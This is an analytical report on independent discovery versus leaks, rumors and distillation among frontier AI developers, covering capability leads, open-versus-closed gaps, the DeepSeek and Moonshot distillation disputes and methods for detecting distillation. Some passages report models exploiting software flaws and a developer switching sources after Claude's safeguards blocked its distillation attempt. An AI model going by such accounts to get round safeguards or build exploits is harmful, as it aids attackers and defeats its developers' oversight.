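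The model and the talk together explain most of the coincidence. If each team had been equally likely to solve the problem on any day since 2019, the chance of both solving it on the same day would have been about 1 in 2,500. Ragavan said the idea was about two weeks and a day old. If both teams were bound to succeed within 15 days of the talk, the chance was 1 in 15. He had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, so the new model is probably why he succeeded this time.

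### When the discoverer is a model

The people in this case worked independently, but one developer's model supplied the main ideas for both papers. The case therefore shows that releasing a model can lead its users to the same discovery even if they never communicate, but not whether rival developers would find the same things.

PostQuantum's *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* discusses how this affects the checking of results. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that threatened new encryption standards. Within eight days, two people had separately found the same mistake in it. Their agreement was convincing because two people tend to overlook different things, but if they consult the same model they may overlook the same thing, even if they ask different questions and get different answers.

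Human experts also share textbooks and teachers, so they were never completely independent. PostQuantum accepts this but argues that people with similar training still make different mistakes. It also concedes that the July papers are only a warning. The teams agreed on a correct answer, perhaps because the problem had one natural solution. That doesn't show they would have missed the same error. Lean removes much of the worry about checking because it is an ordinary program that shares no weights with the model that wrote the proof, but it can't establish where an idea came from.

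OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are separate networks, so their agreement is stronger evidence of independent discovery. But both companies train on much of the same published mathematics. If a few known tools are enough to refute ETH, two models that have learned those tools may combine them in the same way without any contact between the companies. The matching running times fit that explanation, though the models' different results on First Proof suggest that shared training text does not make them interchangeable.

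Even if the two proofs were fully independent, they would not show how both companies came to have models capable of finding them. Anthropic needed a model about as good as OpenAI's to refute ETH in October, though it did not need a leak about 3-SAT. Its researchers could have built that model through their own work, from published methods or with the help of leaks, and the date of a theorem doesn't show which.

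Other major results that autumn each came from only one company. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) credits Alpöge and Anthropic with proving the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI with finding the exact exponent for multiplying large matrices, 9/4. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 41 days, according to 凤凰网. The single-company results may reflect real differences in what the two companies could do, or they may be forestalled multiples, which the other company would have found had the first not announced them.

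## Capabilities that one developer held alone, by release date and by internal date

A theorem that only one company has proved may be a forestalled multiple, meaning that others would have proved it if the first proof hadn't appeared. Models are easier to judge because a company still needs a good model of its own after a rival releases a better one, so the record eventually shows how long it took to catch up. The best evidence against parallel discovery comes from capabilities that took rivals a long time to match, or that put one developer far ahead. The strongest candidates are GPT-3, GPT-4, AlphaFold2, AlphaFold3 and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in 2026.

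In the table, another developer's model counts as a match if it reached the same level on the same benchmark and was not built from the first model's weights or outputs. Its developer may have read the first developer's papers. Outsiders can rarely rule out distillation, so the table includes a match unless there is good public evidence that the model was distilled from the first.

| Model | First public date | First credible match | Interval | Main advantage |
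|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | AI21's Jurassic-1, 11 August 2021 | 14 months | computing power and engineering |
| DeepMind's AlphaFold2 | 30 November 2020 | none before DeepMind published the method on 15 July 2021 | over 7 months | method |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 4 March 2024 | 12 months | computing power and undisclosed engineering |
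| Google DeepMind's AlphaFold3 | 8 May 2024 | Chai Discovery's Chai-1, 9 September 2024 | 4 months | engineering |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by 30 June 2026 | under 3 months | undisclosed |

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3's lead did not depend on a secret method. OpenAI's paper gave the number of layers, the sources of the text and the length of training, so anyone could work out what a copy would cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to

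$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A thousand GPUs of that time, each managing 30 trillion operations a second, would have needed about four months. Few organizations had that many, or the software to keep them all busy.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, reported that Jurassic-1 did about as well as GPT-3 on tests from OpenAI's paper. Huawei and the Korean company Naver had announced models with about 200 billion weights in April and May 2021, but these worked mainly in Chinese and Korean, so they can't be fairly compared with GPT-3 on the same benchmarks. If Huawei's model counts, GPT-3's lead was 11 months.

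OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training data and training method secret. For roughly a year, GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* names Claude 3 Opus as the model that ended this lead.

Google could claim to have matched GPT-4 earlier. On 6 December 2023 it announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. But Google got its figure by sampling 32 chains of thought per question. When both models simply answered after seeing five examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, and GPT-4 was still ahead. Accepting Google's comparison would cut GPT-4's lead to about nine months.

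Much of that lead came from computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about 67 times as many as GPT-3. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, took 1/26 as many as GPT-4 and scored 113 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with less than a sixth of GPT-4's computation, so better methods and data could eventually make up for most of the difference in computing power.

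Google doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had plenty of chips in 2022. It may have lacked some of OpenAI's engineering knowledge, or it may have started a comparable project later. OpenAI's secrecy makes it hard to tell which.

### AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3

DeepMind led with AlphaFold2 mainly because other groups lacked its design, and much less because of computing power or data. About a quarter of the training examples were known structures from the public Protein Data Bank, and the rest were the model's own predictions for protein sequences from another public database. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which was within reach of a large university. In the 2020 blind test of protein structure prediction, AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of around 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

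The University of Washington group's RoseTTAFold, released as a preprint in June 2021, came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. The next month DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code, which later groups could build on. DeepMind's lead was therefore at least seven and a half months, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted without that publication. RoseTTAFold's progress suggests that a group with DeepMind's resources might not have needed much longer to catch up.

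AlphaFold3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind described the design in detail in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code for six months, offering only a website that restricted what users could submit. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, built its own model, Chai-1, without that code. On a test of predicting how small molecules sit in proteins, Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 76% for AlphaFold3. Withholding the code while publishing the method therefore protected DeepMind's lead for about four months.

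### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, which would be useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave access to a few partners, including organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

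The size of this lead depends on which skill is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which uses the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

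*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in Mythos's favor about 18% of the time, so this result by itself is weak evidence that Mythos is better. Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

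Mythos's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already checked it with several AI tools, and Mythos found only one more flaw, a minor one.

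The first good candidate for matching Mythos Preview is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI initially offered only to trusted partners. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, puts the two models on par on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. A comparison across more benchmarks might give a later date. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5, a modest improvement, on 9 June, so matching Mythos Preview did not necessarily mean that OpenAI had caught up.

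Anthropic has not explained how it made Mythos so capable. It attributes the jump to factors other than AI speeding up its research, so the main cause could have been a larger model, different data or a new training method.

### Correcting for time spent in-house

All these intervals run from one public date to another. To correct them, let $L_r$ be the lead by release date, $d_1$ the time the leader kept its model in-house and $d_2$ the time the follower did. The lead by internal date is then

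$$L_i = L_r + d_1 - d_2.$$

The correction lengthens the lead if the leader waited longer than the follower to release, and shortens it if the follower waited longer. If the follower waited long enough, $L_i$ is negative, and the apparent follower had the capability first.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, after further work on safety and testing. Anthropic hasn't said when it finished Claude 3 Opus, but the model's training data ran to August 2023, so Anthropic had the finished model for at most about seven months before releasing it. GPT-4's lead by internal date was therefore between 12 and 19 months.

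GPT-3's lead was shorter by internal date than by release date. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, in November and December 2020 but did not publish it until 8 December 2021. Gopher scored 60% on MMLU, compared with 44% for GPT-3. DeepMind had therefore passed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI's paper, but another seven months went by before a public model matched it.

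| Leader and follower by release date | Lead by release date | Leader's time in-house | Follower's time in-house | Lead by internal date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Gopher | 18 months | 0–7 months | 11 months | 7–14 months |
| GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 12 months | 7 months | 0–7 months | 12–19 months |
| Jurassic-1 and Gopher | 4 months | unknown | 11 months | Gopher probably first, by up to 7 months |
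| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol | under 3 months | up to 6 weeks | unknown | up to 4 months |

The range for GPT-3 reflects uncertainty about when OpenAI finished it. The earliest possible date is October 2019, when its training text ends. Jurassic-1 came out before Gopher, but to be first by internal date as well, AI21 would have had to finish it more than seven months before releasing it.

Internal dates are inexact because developers keep improving a model before release. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint, a copy saved during development, was close to GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity tasks, while the April version was much stronger. If staff had that checkpoint in February, Anthropic reached GPT-5.5's level 58 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But OpenAI must have had its model for some time before releasing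 it. If OpenAI had finished GPT-5.5 eight weeks before release, the two companies would have reached that level at almost the same time.

### Successes that nobody announced

Using internal dates instead of release dates works only for models that eventually become public. A developer can abandon a model, keep it for internal use or fold its methods into a later product without ever giving a date. These unreported successes can make capabilities that only one developer had look more or less common than they were.

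Suppose two companies develop 100 capabilities between them, 40 that only one company has and 60 that both have. If each company hides a random 30% of its capabilities, the public sees 28 of the 40 that only one company has. It also sees about 29 that both have announced and about 25 that both have but only one has announced. Because those 25 also appear to belong to only one company, the apparent share of single-company capabilities is 64% of those visible, although the true share is 40%.

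Companies hide things selectively, though. OpenAI released its proof about VP and VNP within hours of Anthropic's, and says it had held the proof for 17 days. If companies announce everything that a rival has also achieved but hide 70% of what they alone can do, the public sees all 60 multiples and only 12 singletons, so the apparent share of singletons falls to 17%. Without knowing what companies hide, nobody can tell which of these distortions is larger.

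A single disclosure can greatly change how far ahead a developer appears to be. If Anthropic had not publicly described Mythos Preview before it released Mythos 5 on 9 June, its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked like three weeks at most instead of twelve, and GPT-5.5 would have looked like the most advanced model for cybersecurity in April.

### Gaps between the leading companies

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder, the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it, and a typical model held it for about seven weeks.

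A company can displace its own model, so seven weeks doesn't measure how quickly rivals catch up. In Epoch AI's published list of record scores, OpenAI's o3-pro came directly after its o3. The time rivals take also depends on the benchmark. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics within 46 days of o1's full release, but o1 kept its place on the broader index until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March 2025.

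By mid-2026 the measured differences between the top models were very small. ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 161 on the index, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents less than four weeks of progress. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro had run from 156 to 167 in the spring, so a one-point lead means almost nothing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found on 17 July that Claude Fable 5's lead on a different index had shrunk from four points to one since early June. The top three models on that index came from three different companies and were within three points of each other.

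### Gaps between open and closed models, and between China and the United States

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are easier to compare with closed ones because outsiders can test both. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open model and the most recent date when the best available model was not clearly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

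This method favors the open models because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulations that resample the benchmark results. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the gap grows to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is almost seven months of progress. The six-month figure therefore probably better matches what most people mean by catching up.

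Public benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are, since developers can tune the models to do well on those tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. The gap between open and closed models was about twice as large on the private benchmarks as on the public ones.

Two government institutes have measured the gap more narrowly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind on the networks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it tested models on only a few networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)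 found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cybersecurity and to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall.

| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open and closed models, many benchmarks | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed models, public benchmarks | – | 4–6 months |
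| *How far behind are open models?* | open and closed models, private benchmarks | – | 8–10 months |
| AISI | open and closed models, cybersecurity | January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | open and closed models, cybersecurity | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

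The gap between Chinese and American models overlaps with the gap between open and closed ones, because most of the best open models now come from China. In earlier years, Meta's Llama models, which were open and American, probably kept the open–closed gap smaller than the Chinese–American one.

A developer's choice of benchmarks can considerably change how large a capability gap appears. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks in July 2026. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A reader who saw only the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol might conclude that there was no gap, although Moonshot itself considered K3 the weaker model overall.

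AISI warned that its 2026 figures might not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* partly answers this by reporting that the best open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind at cybersecurity. It also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. That is easier than what Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, because a published fix shows where the flaw is.

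## How to tell independent discovery from leaks, rumors and distillation

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have each released models within months of comparable American ones, and American companies or officials have accused all three of distillation. Several kinds of evidence can help to show how a developer caught up:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated code and drafts | a developer had the idea before the rival's work was visible | developers usually keep these records themselves |
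| Citations | the authors knew of a work when they finished writing | they may have learned of it late, or left it out |
| Staff moves | someone could have carried the idea | leading companies hire from one another all the time |
| Shared arbitrary choices or errors | copying | both may come from a common ancestor |
| Differences in method | the second developer did not follow the first one's recipe | distillation doesn't need the recipe |
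| Account and API logs | who questioned a model, and about what | they don't show what happened to the answers |
| Statistical traces in outputs | one model's text resembles another's | web text can produce the same resemblance |

Dates are most convincing when someone other than the developer controls them, as the Protein Data Bank does for protein structures. A developer can also date its work without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash. If OpenAI had posted a hash of its VP and VNP proof on 6 November, anyone could now check that it had the proof by then.

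A staff move shows only that a leak was possible. For almost any pair of similar models, an investigator could find someone who had moved between the two developers, whether or not that person had passed anything on. The move is stronger evidence of a leak if dated records show that the new employer changed direction soon afterwards.

### Why arbitrary details are stronger evidence

Two developers may share a good idea simply because it is good. A shared detail that serves no purpose is harder to explain. Let $C$ mean that the second developer copied, $I$ that it worked independently, and $E$ that the two products share some feature. Bayes' theorem gives

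$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(I \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid I)}.$$

If 80% of competent teams would use an idea anyway, a copier is at most 1.25 times as likely to use it as an independent team. If the probability of copying was 50% beforehand, finding the idea in both products raises it to at most 56%. A shared unusual constant is stronger evidence. If an independent team would choose that constant 2% of the time and a copier would keep it half the time, a copier is 25 times as likely to have it, and finding it in both products raises the probability of copying from 50% to 96%.

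Shared errors are even better evidence of copying, because nobody has a reason to choose an error. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas phone company, put invented entries in its directory to catch copiers, and four of them appeared in Feist Publications' directory. Feist still won in the US Supreme Court in 1991, because evidence of copying was not enough to make it illegal when copyright did not protect the plain facts in a phone book.

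A shared detail proves little if both developers inherited it. Kaiokendev and Meta's team both started with an arbitrary rotary base of 10,000 because both got it from LLaMA. The identical running times in OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of ETH may likewise come from shared published tools.

### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence. Users had also noticed that V3, the model R1 was built on, sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which looks like the kind of shared error that reveals copying.

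DeepSeek offered another explanation in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek added details about its training data in response to the referees' comments. It wrote that it had pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally added such answers in the last stage of pretraining. It also told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

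Resemblance to a chatbot is much weaker evidence of distillation if the web is full of chatbot answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having been distilled from ChatGPT, and every model distilled from ChatGPT sometimes calls itself ChatGPT. If only 2% of other models do so, seeing the model call itself ChatGPT raises the probability of distillation to 98%. If half of other models do so because they trained on recent web text, the probability rises only to 67%.

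DeepSeek's statement about web pages covers only pretraining. DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on examples of non-reasoning tasks, some of them from V3's fine-tuning data. Neither that statement nor the one about reasoning examples rules out OpenAI's models as a source of the non-reasoning examples.

The US government made a broader accusation in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Most of the 12 came out too late to have helped with the original R1. Claude 3.7 appeared five weeks after it, and GPT-5 in August 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. But they date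 the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. The older models on the list are versions of GPT-4, which did not reason at length as o1 did, and o1 is not on the list.

DeepSeek's best evidence that R1's reasoning did not come from o1 is its reinforcement-learning experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model older than o1. Text from OpenAI's models almost certainly contributed something to R1, as DeepSeek accepts, and it is plausible that DeepSeek deliberately distilled older models. There is much less public evidence that R1's reasoning came from o1.

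### What account logs can show

A company that sells access to its model can look for copying in its own records. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with campaigns by seven Chinese developers:

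| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May–July) |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
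| SenseTime | – | no count |

Anthropic identified the developers from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its public product plans. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic did not publish the logs. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and used the February accusation to argue for export controls.

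Anthropic reports that some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers, which provides a reward for reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate. Even perfect logs of these and other exchanges wouldn't show how much the exchanges improved DeepSeek's models.

Logs also don't reveal copying done through third parties. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had saved other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to resell access to American models, probably to collect conversations in the same way. In such cases, the accounts may belong to ordinary users with no connection to the developer doing the copying.

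### Copying behavior and learning the method

A developer that distills a rival's model gets its answers but not the training data, settings or failed experiments behind them, so it may have to distill the rival's next model too.

MiniMax's behavior illustrates this dependence. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Z.ai tried to distill Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's model, using an older Claude to grade the answers. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes allegations that both companies also changed sources after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. A developer that had learned the underlying method would have less need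 for each new model's outputs.

The distinction is not always clear. A company can distill a rival's model to get a good starting point, then improve the result with its own reinforcement learning. It can also use a rival's model as a research assistant. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study network designs. Claude could pass on published knowledge this way without revealing how Anthropic trained it.

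### Statistical tests for distillation

Researchers have also looked for signs of distillation in the suspected copy (the student) of an original model (the teacher). *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses the routing patterns of mixture-of-experts models, such as which experts handle which kinds of text and which are used together, because a student tends to pick up its teacher's patterns. Outsiders can't see the routing in closed models, so the method trains a stand-in model on text from each one and compares the stand-ins.

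In one test, the teacher was R1 and the students were versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. Distilled students were 11–62% closer to R1 than other students in how experts specialized, and 11–46% closer in how experts worked together. The separation was smallest on programming contests, at 11% and 12%, but the method classified every student correctly on every set of tasks. Small students with a single known teacher are an easy case, however. R1 and K3 are far larger and had much more training of other kinds, so the method might be less accurate on them.

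*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. An investigator could apply it to a downloaded model without either company's cooperation.

A teacher's developer can make detection easier by planting a watermark, much as Rural planted false phone entries. A secret key marks some possible next tokens as favored, depending on the preceding text, and the software chooses them slightly more often. If the key favors half of all tokens, a suspect model that writes $G$ favored tokens out of $n$ has a score of

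$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}.$$

With 5,200 favored tokens out of 10,000, $z$ is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that counting favored tokens works only where the contexts that determined them recur. It proposes a different test, which calculates how training on the suspect's text and on the teacher's text would each change the weights of a fixed, clean model. The test removes the changes that any text about the same task would cause and measures how well the remaining changes line up. It then checks whether the real key gives a better match than a set of decoy keys. If the student trains further on clean data, the trace can disappear from its text but remains in its weights.

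Any test of this kind can also mislead if a product doesn't run the model it advertises. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar. An investigator who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might then find Claude's style in text that Claude wrote. Testing downloaded weights avoids this problem.

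### Why rumors are the hardest to trace

A rumor can help a rival without leaving any of these traces. If the rival learns only that a problem is solvable, it still has to find a solution, so the code, drafts and mistakes will all be its own. A single remark can tell a company choosing among 32 problems which one a competitor has solved, because that is only five bits of information ($2^5 = 32$).

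The best clue is when a company decided to start working on a problem. If it assigned people and chips days after a rumor spread, the rumor probably influenced the decision, but only the company has records of when it made those assignments. Outsiders know that a rumor prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations because OpenAI acknowledged it.

Ruling out a rumor as the source of the second project requires proof that the project started before the first had succeeded. The protein race between Leiden and Irvine meets this standard, because Leiden had its data months before Irvine did. Few AI companies publish comparable evidence.

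### A test for new cases

A reader can work through a new case in this order:

1. Decide exactly what the two developers share, such as a capability, a method or a particular model's style.
2. Find the earliest reliable date for each, and check whether the second developer could have seen the first one's work in time.
3. Set aside everything that both could have taken from earlier public work.
4. Look for arbitrary choices or errors in what remains, and for differences in method.
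5. Look for a leak or distillation, and ask whether it could have supplied the thing they share.
6. Ask whether the second developer knew that the first had succeeded.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The two models are similar mostly in capability. K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

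The release dates are weaker evidence against distillation than Moonshot's side suggested. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Two weeks is too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but fine-tuning is much faster, and even R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only about eight days. Outside testers had also published scores for Fable 5 in June, so some people had access before 1 July.

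K3's main design features come from Moonshot's own research and published work by others, so distillation is not needed to explain them. There is also no public report of K3 sharing an error with another model that would suggest copying.

There is better evidence of distillation from Claude in general than from Fable 5. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges with Moonshot between May and July, but it says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos models. The attempt on Fable that it describes was by Z.ai, not Moonshot. However, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used Fable 5's outputs for K3. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

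Even 23 million exchanges could not have replaced pretraining. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 23 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain the smaller V3. They could still have made a large difference in fine-tuning. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought K3 was too good for distillation to explain its performance. His view is compatible with OpenAI's later accusation, because Moonshot could have distilled American models and still done most of the work itself.

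Other replies are less conclusive. China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Some of the experts in Shen's article objected that nobody had shown evidence and that copyright doesn't cover a model's outputs. The copyright objection is about the law, as in the Feist case, and doesn't bear on whether Moonshot copied.

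Moonshot certainly knew what its rivals' models could do, so it knew those capabilities were achievable. Most likely, it designed and pretrained K3 largely on its own, using published research, and Claude's outputs improved the finished model by an unknown amount.

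## How long leads would last if nothing leaked

One way to approach this question is to imagine that, in each of the eight cases, developers had begun keeping secrets just before the first of them succeeded, while older work stayed public. The table gives a judgment on whether the second developer would still have found the technique at about the same time. "Probably" marks a judgment that could well be wrong, and "doubtful" means that the evidence barely favors either answer.

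| Case | Interval | Common ancestor | Likely route of the second arrival | Level 1: no private leaks | Level 2: no publication either | Level 3: existence hidden too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go network with tree search: Facebook, DeepMind | 2–3 months | move predictors of 2014 | common ancestor | yes | yes | yes |
| Pretraining on general text: ULMFiT, GPT | 5 months | Dai and Le, 2015 | reading the first paper | yes | probably not | probably not |
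| Written reasoning steps: GPT-3 users, Google | 16–18 months | Ling and colleagues, 2017 | common ancestor (doubtful) | yes | probably | probably |
| Large mixtures of experts: Google, other companies | about 4 years | papers of 1991 and 2013–2015 | reading Google's papers | yes | doubtful | doubtful |
| Rescaled rotary positions: kaiokendev, Meta | days | RoPE and LLaMA | no contact | yes | yes | probably |
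| Reasoning models: OpenAI, DeepSeek | 2–4 months | STaR and related work | existence signal | yes | probably | doubtful |
| Computer-use agents: Anthropic, OpenAI | 3 months | World of Bits, 2017 | common ancestor | yes | yes | probably |
| Refuting ETH: OpenAI, Anthropic | same day, by their own dates | published work on 3-SAT | no contact (doubtful) | probably | probably | probably |

Stopping private leaks would have changed little in any row of the table. The clearest exception is a case not in the table, in which OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes equations because of a rumor about Anthropic. Ending publication would have had a larger effect, mainly on pretraining and mixtures of experts.

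The table makes catching up look easier than it is. It includes only techniques that a second developer found, and two developers with the same technique can still differ widely in performance, as Facebook and DeepMind did in Go.

### Waiting for one technique

Economists have modeled research races since the 1970s, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists a 1979 paper by Loury among the earliest models. A very simple version is enough here. A company has found a technique, and each of its $n$ rivals would need $T$ months on average to find it, with the same chance of success every month. The chance that the lead lasts longer than $t$ months is

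$$P(\text{lead} > t) = \left(e^{-t/T}\right)^n = e^{-nt/T},$$

which makes the expected lead $T/n$. If $T$ is 24 months, four rivals give an expected lead of 6 months, and a single rival gives 24. The chance of staying ahead for more than a year is 14% with four rivals and 61% with one.

This is the lead over whichever rival finds the technique next. Any particular rival still needs 24 months on average, so a company could be half a year ahead of its nearest competitor and two years ahead of the one it worries about most. Secrecy lengthens the lead by raising $T$, because rivals search more slowly without papers and hints.

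Dividing by $n$ also assumes that the rivals search independently. If all four try the same approaches in the same order, they act more like one searcher than four, so the expected lead is closer to 24 months than to 6.

Techniques also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose each rival would need an average of 4 months to find half of them and 44 months to find the other half, so the overall average is still 24. With four independent rivals, the expected leads are 1 month and 11 months. The average lead is still 6 months, but the chance of a lead longer than two years rises from about 2% to nearly 6%, so a record of mostly short leads doesn't rule out an occasional very long one.

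### Many steps in a row

A frontier model depends on many techniques, and some are useful only once others work. Suppose two labs must each complete nine steps in order. Each step takes 4 months on average, again with a constant chance of success per month, and the labs share nothing. After $m$ steps, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_m = 4\sqrt{2m} \text{ months}.$$

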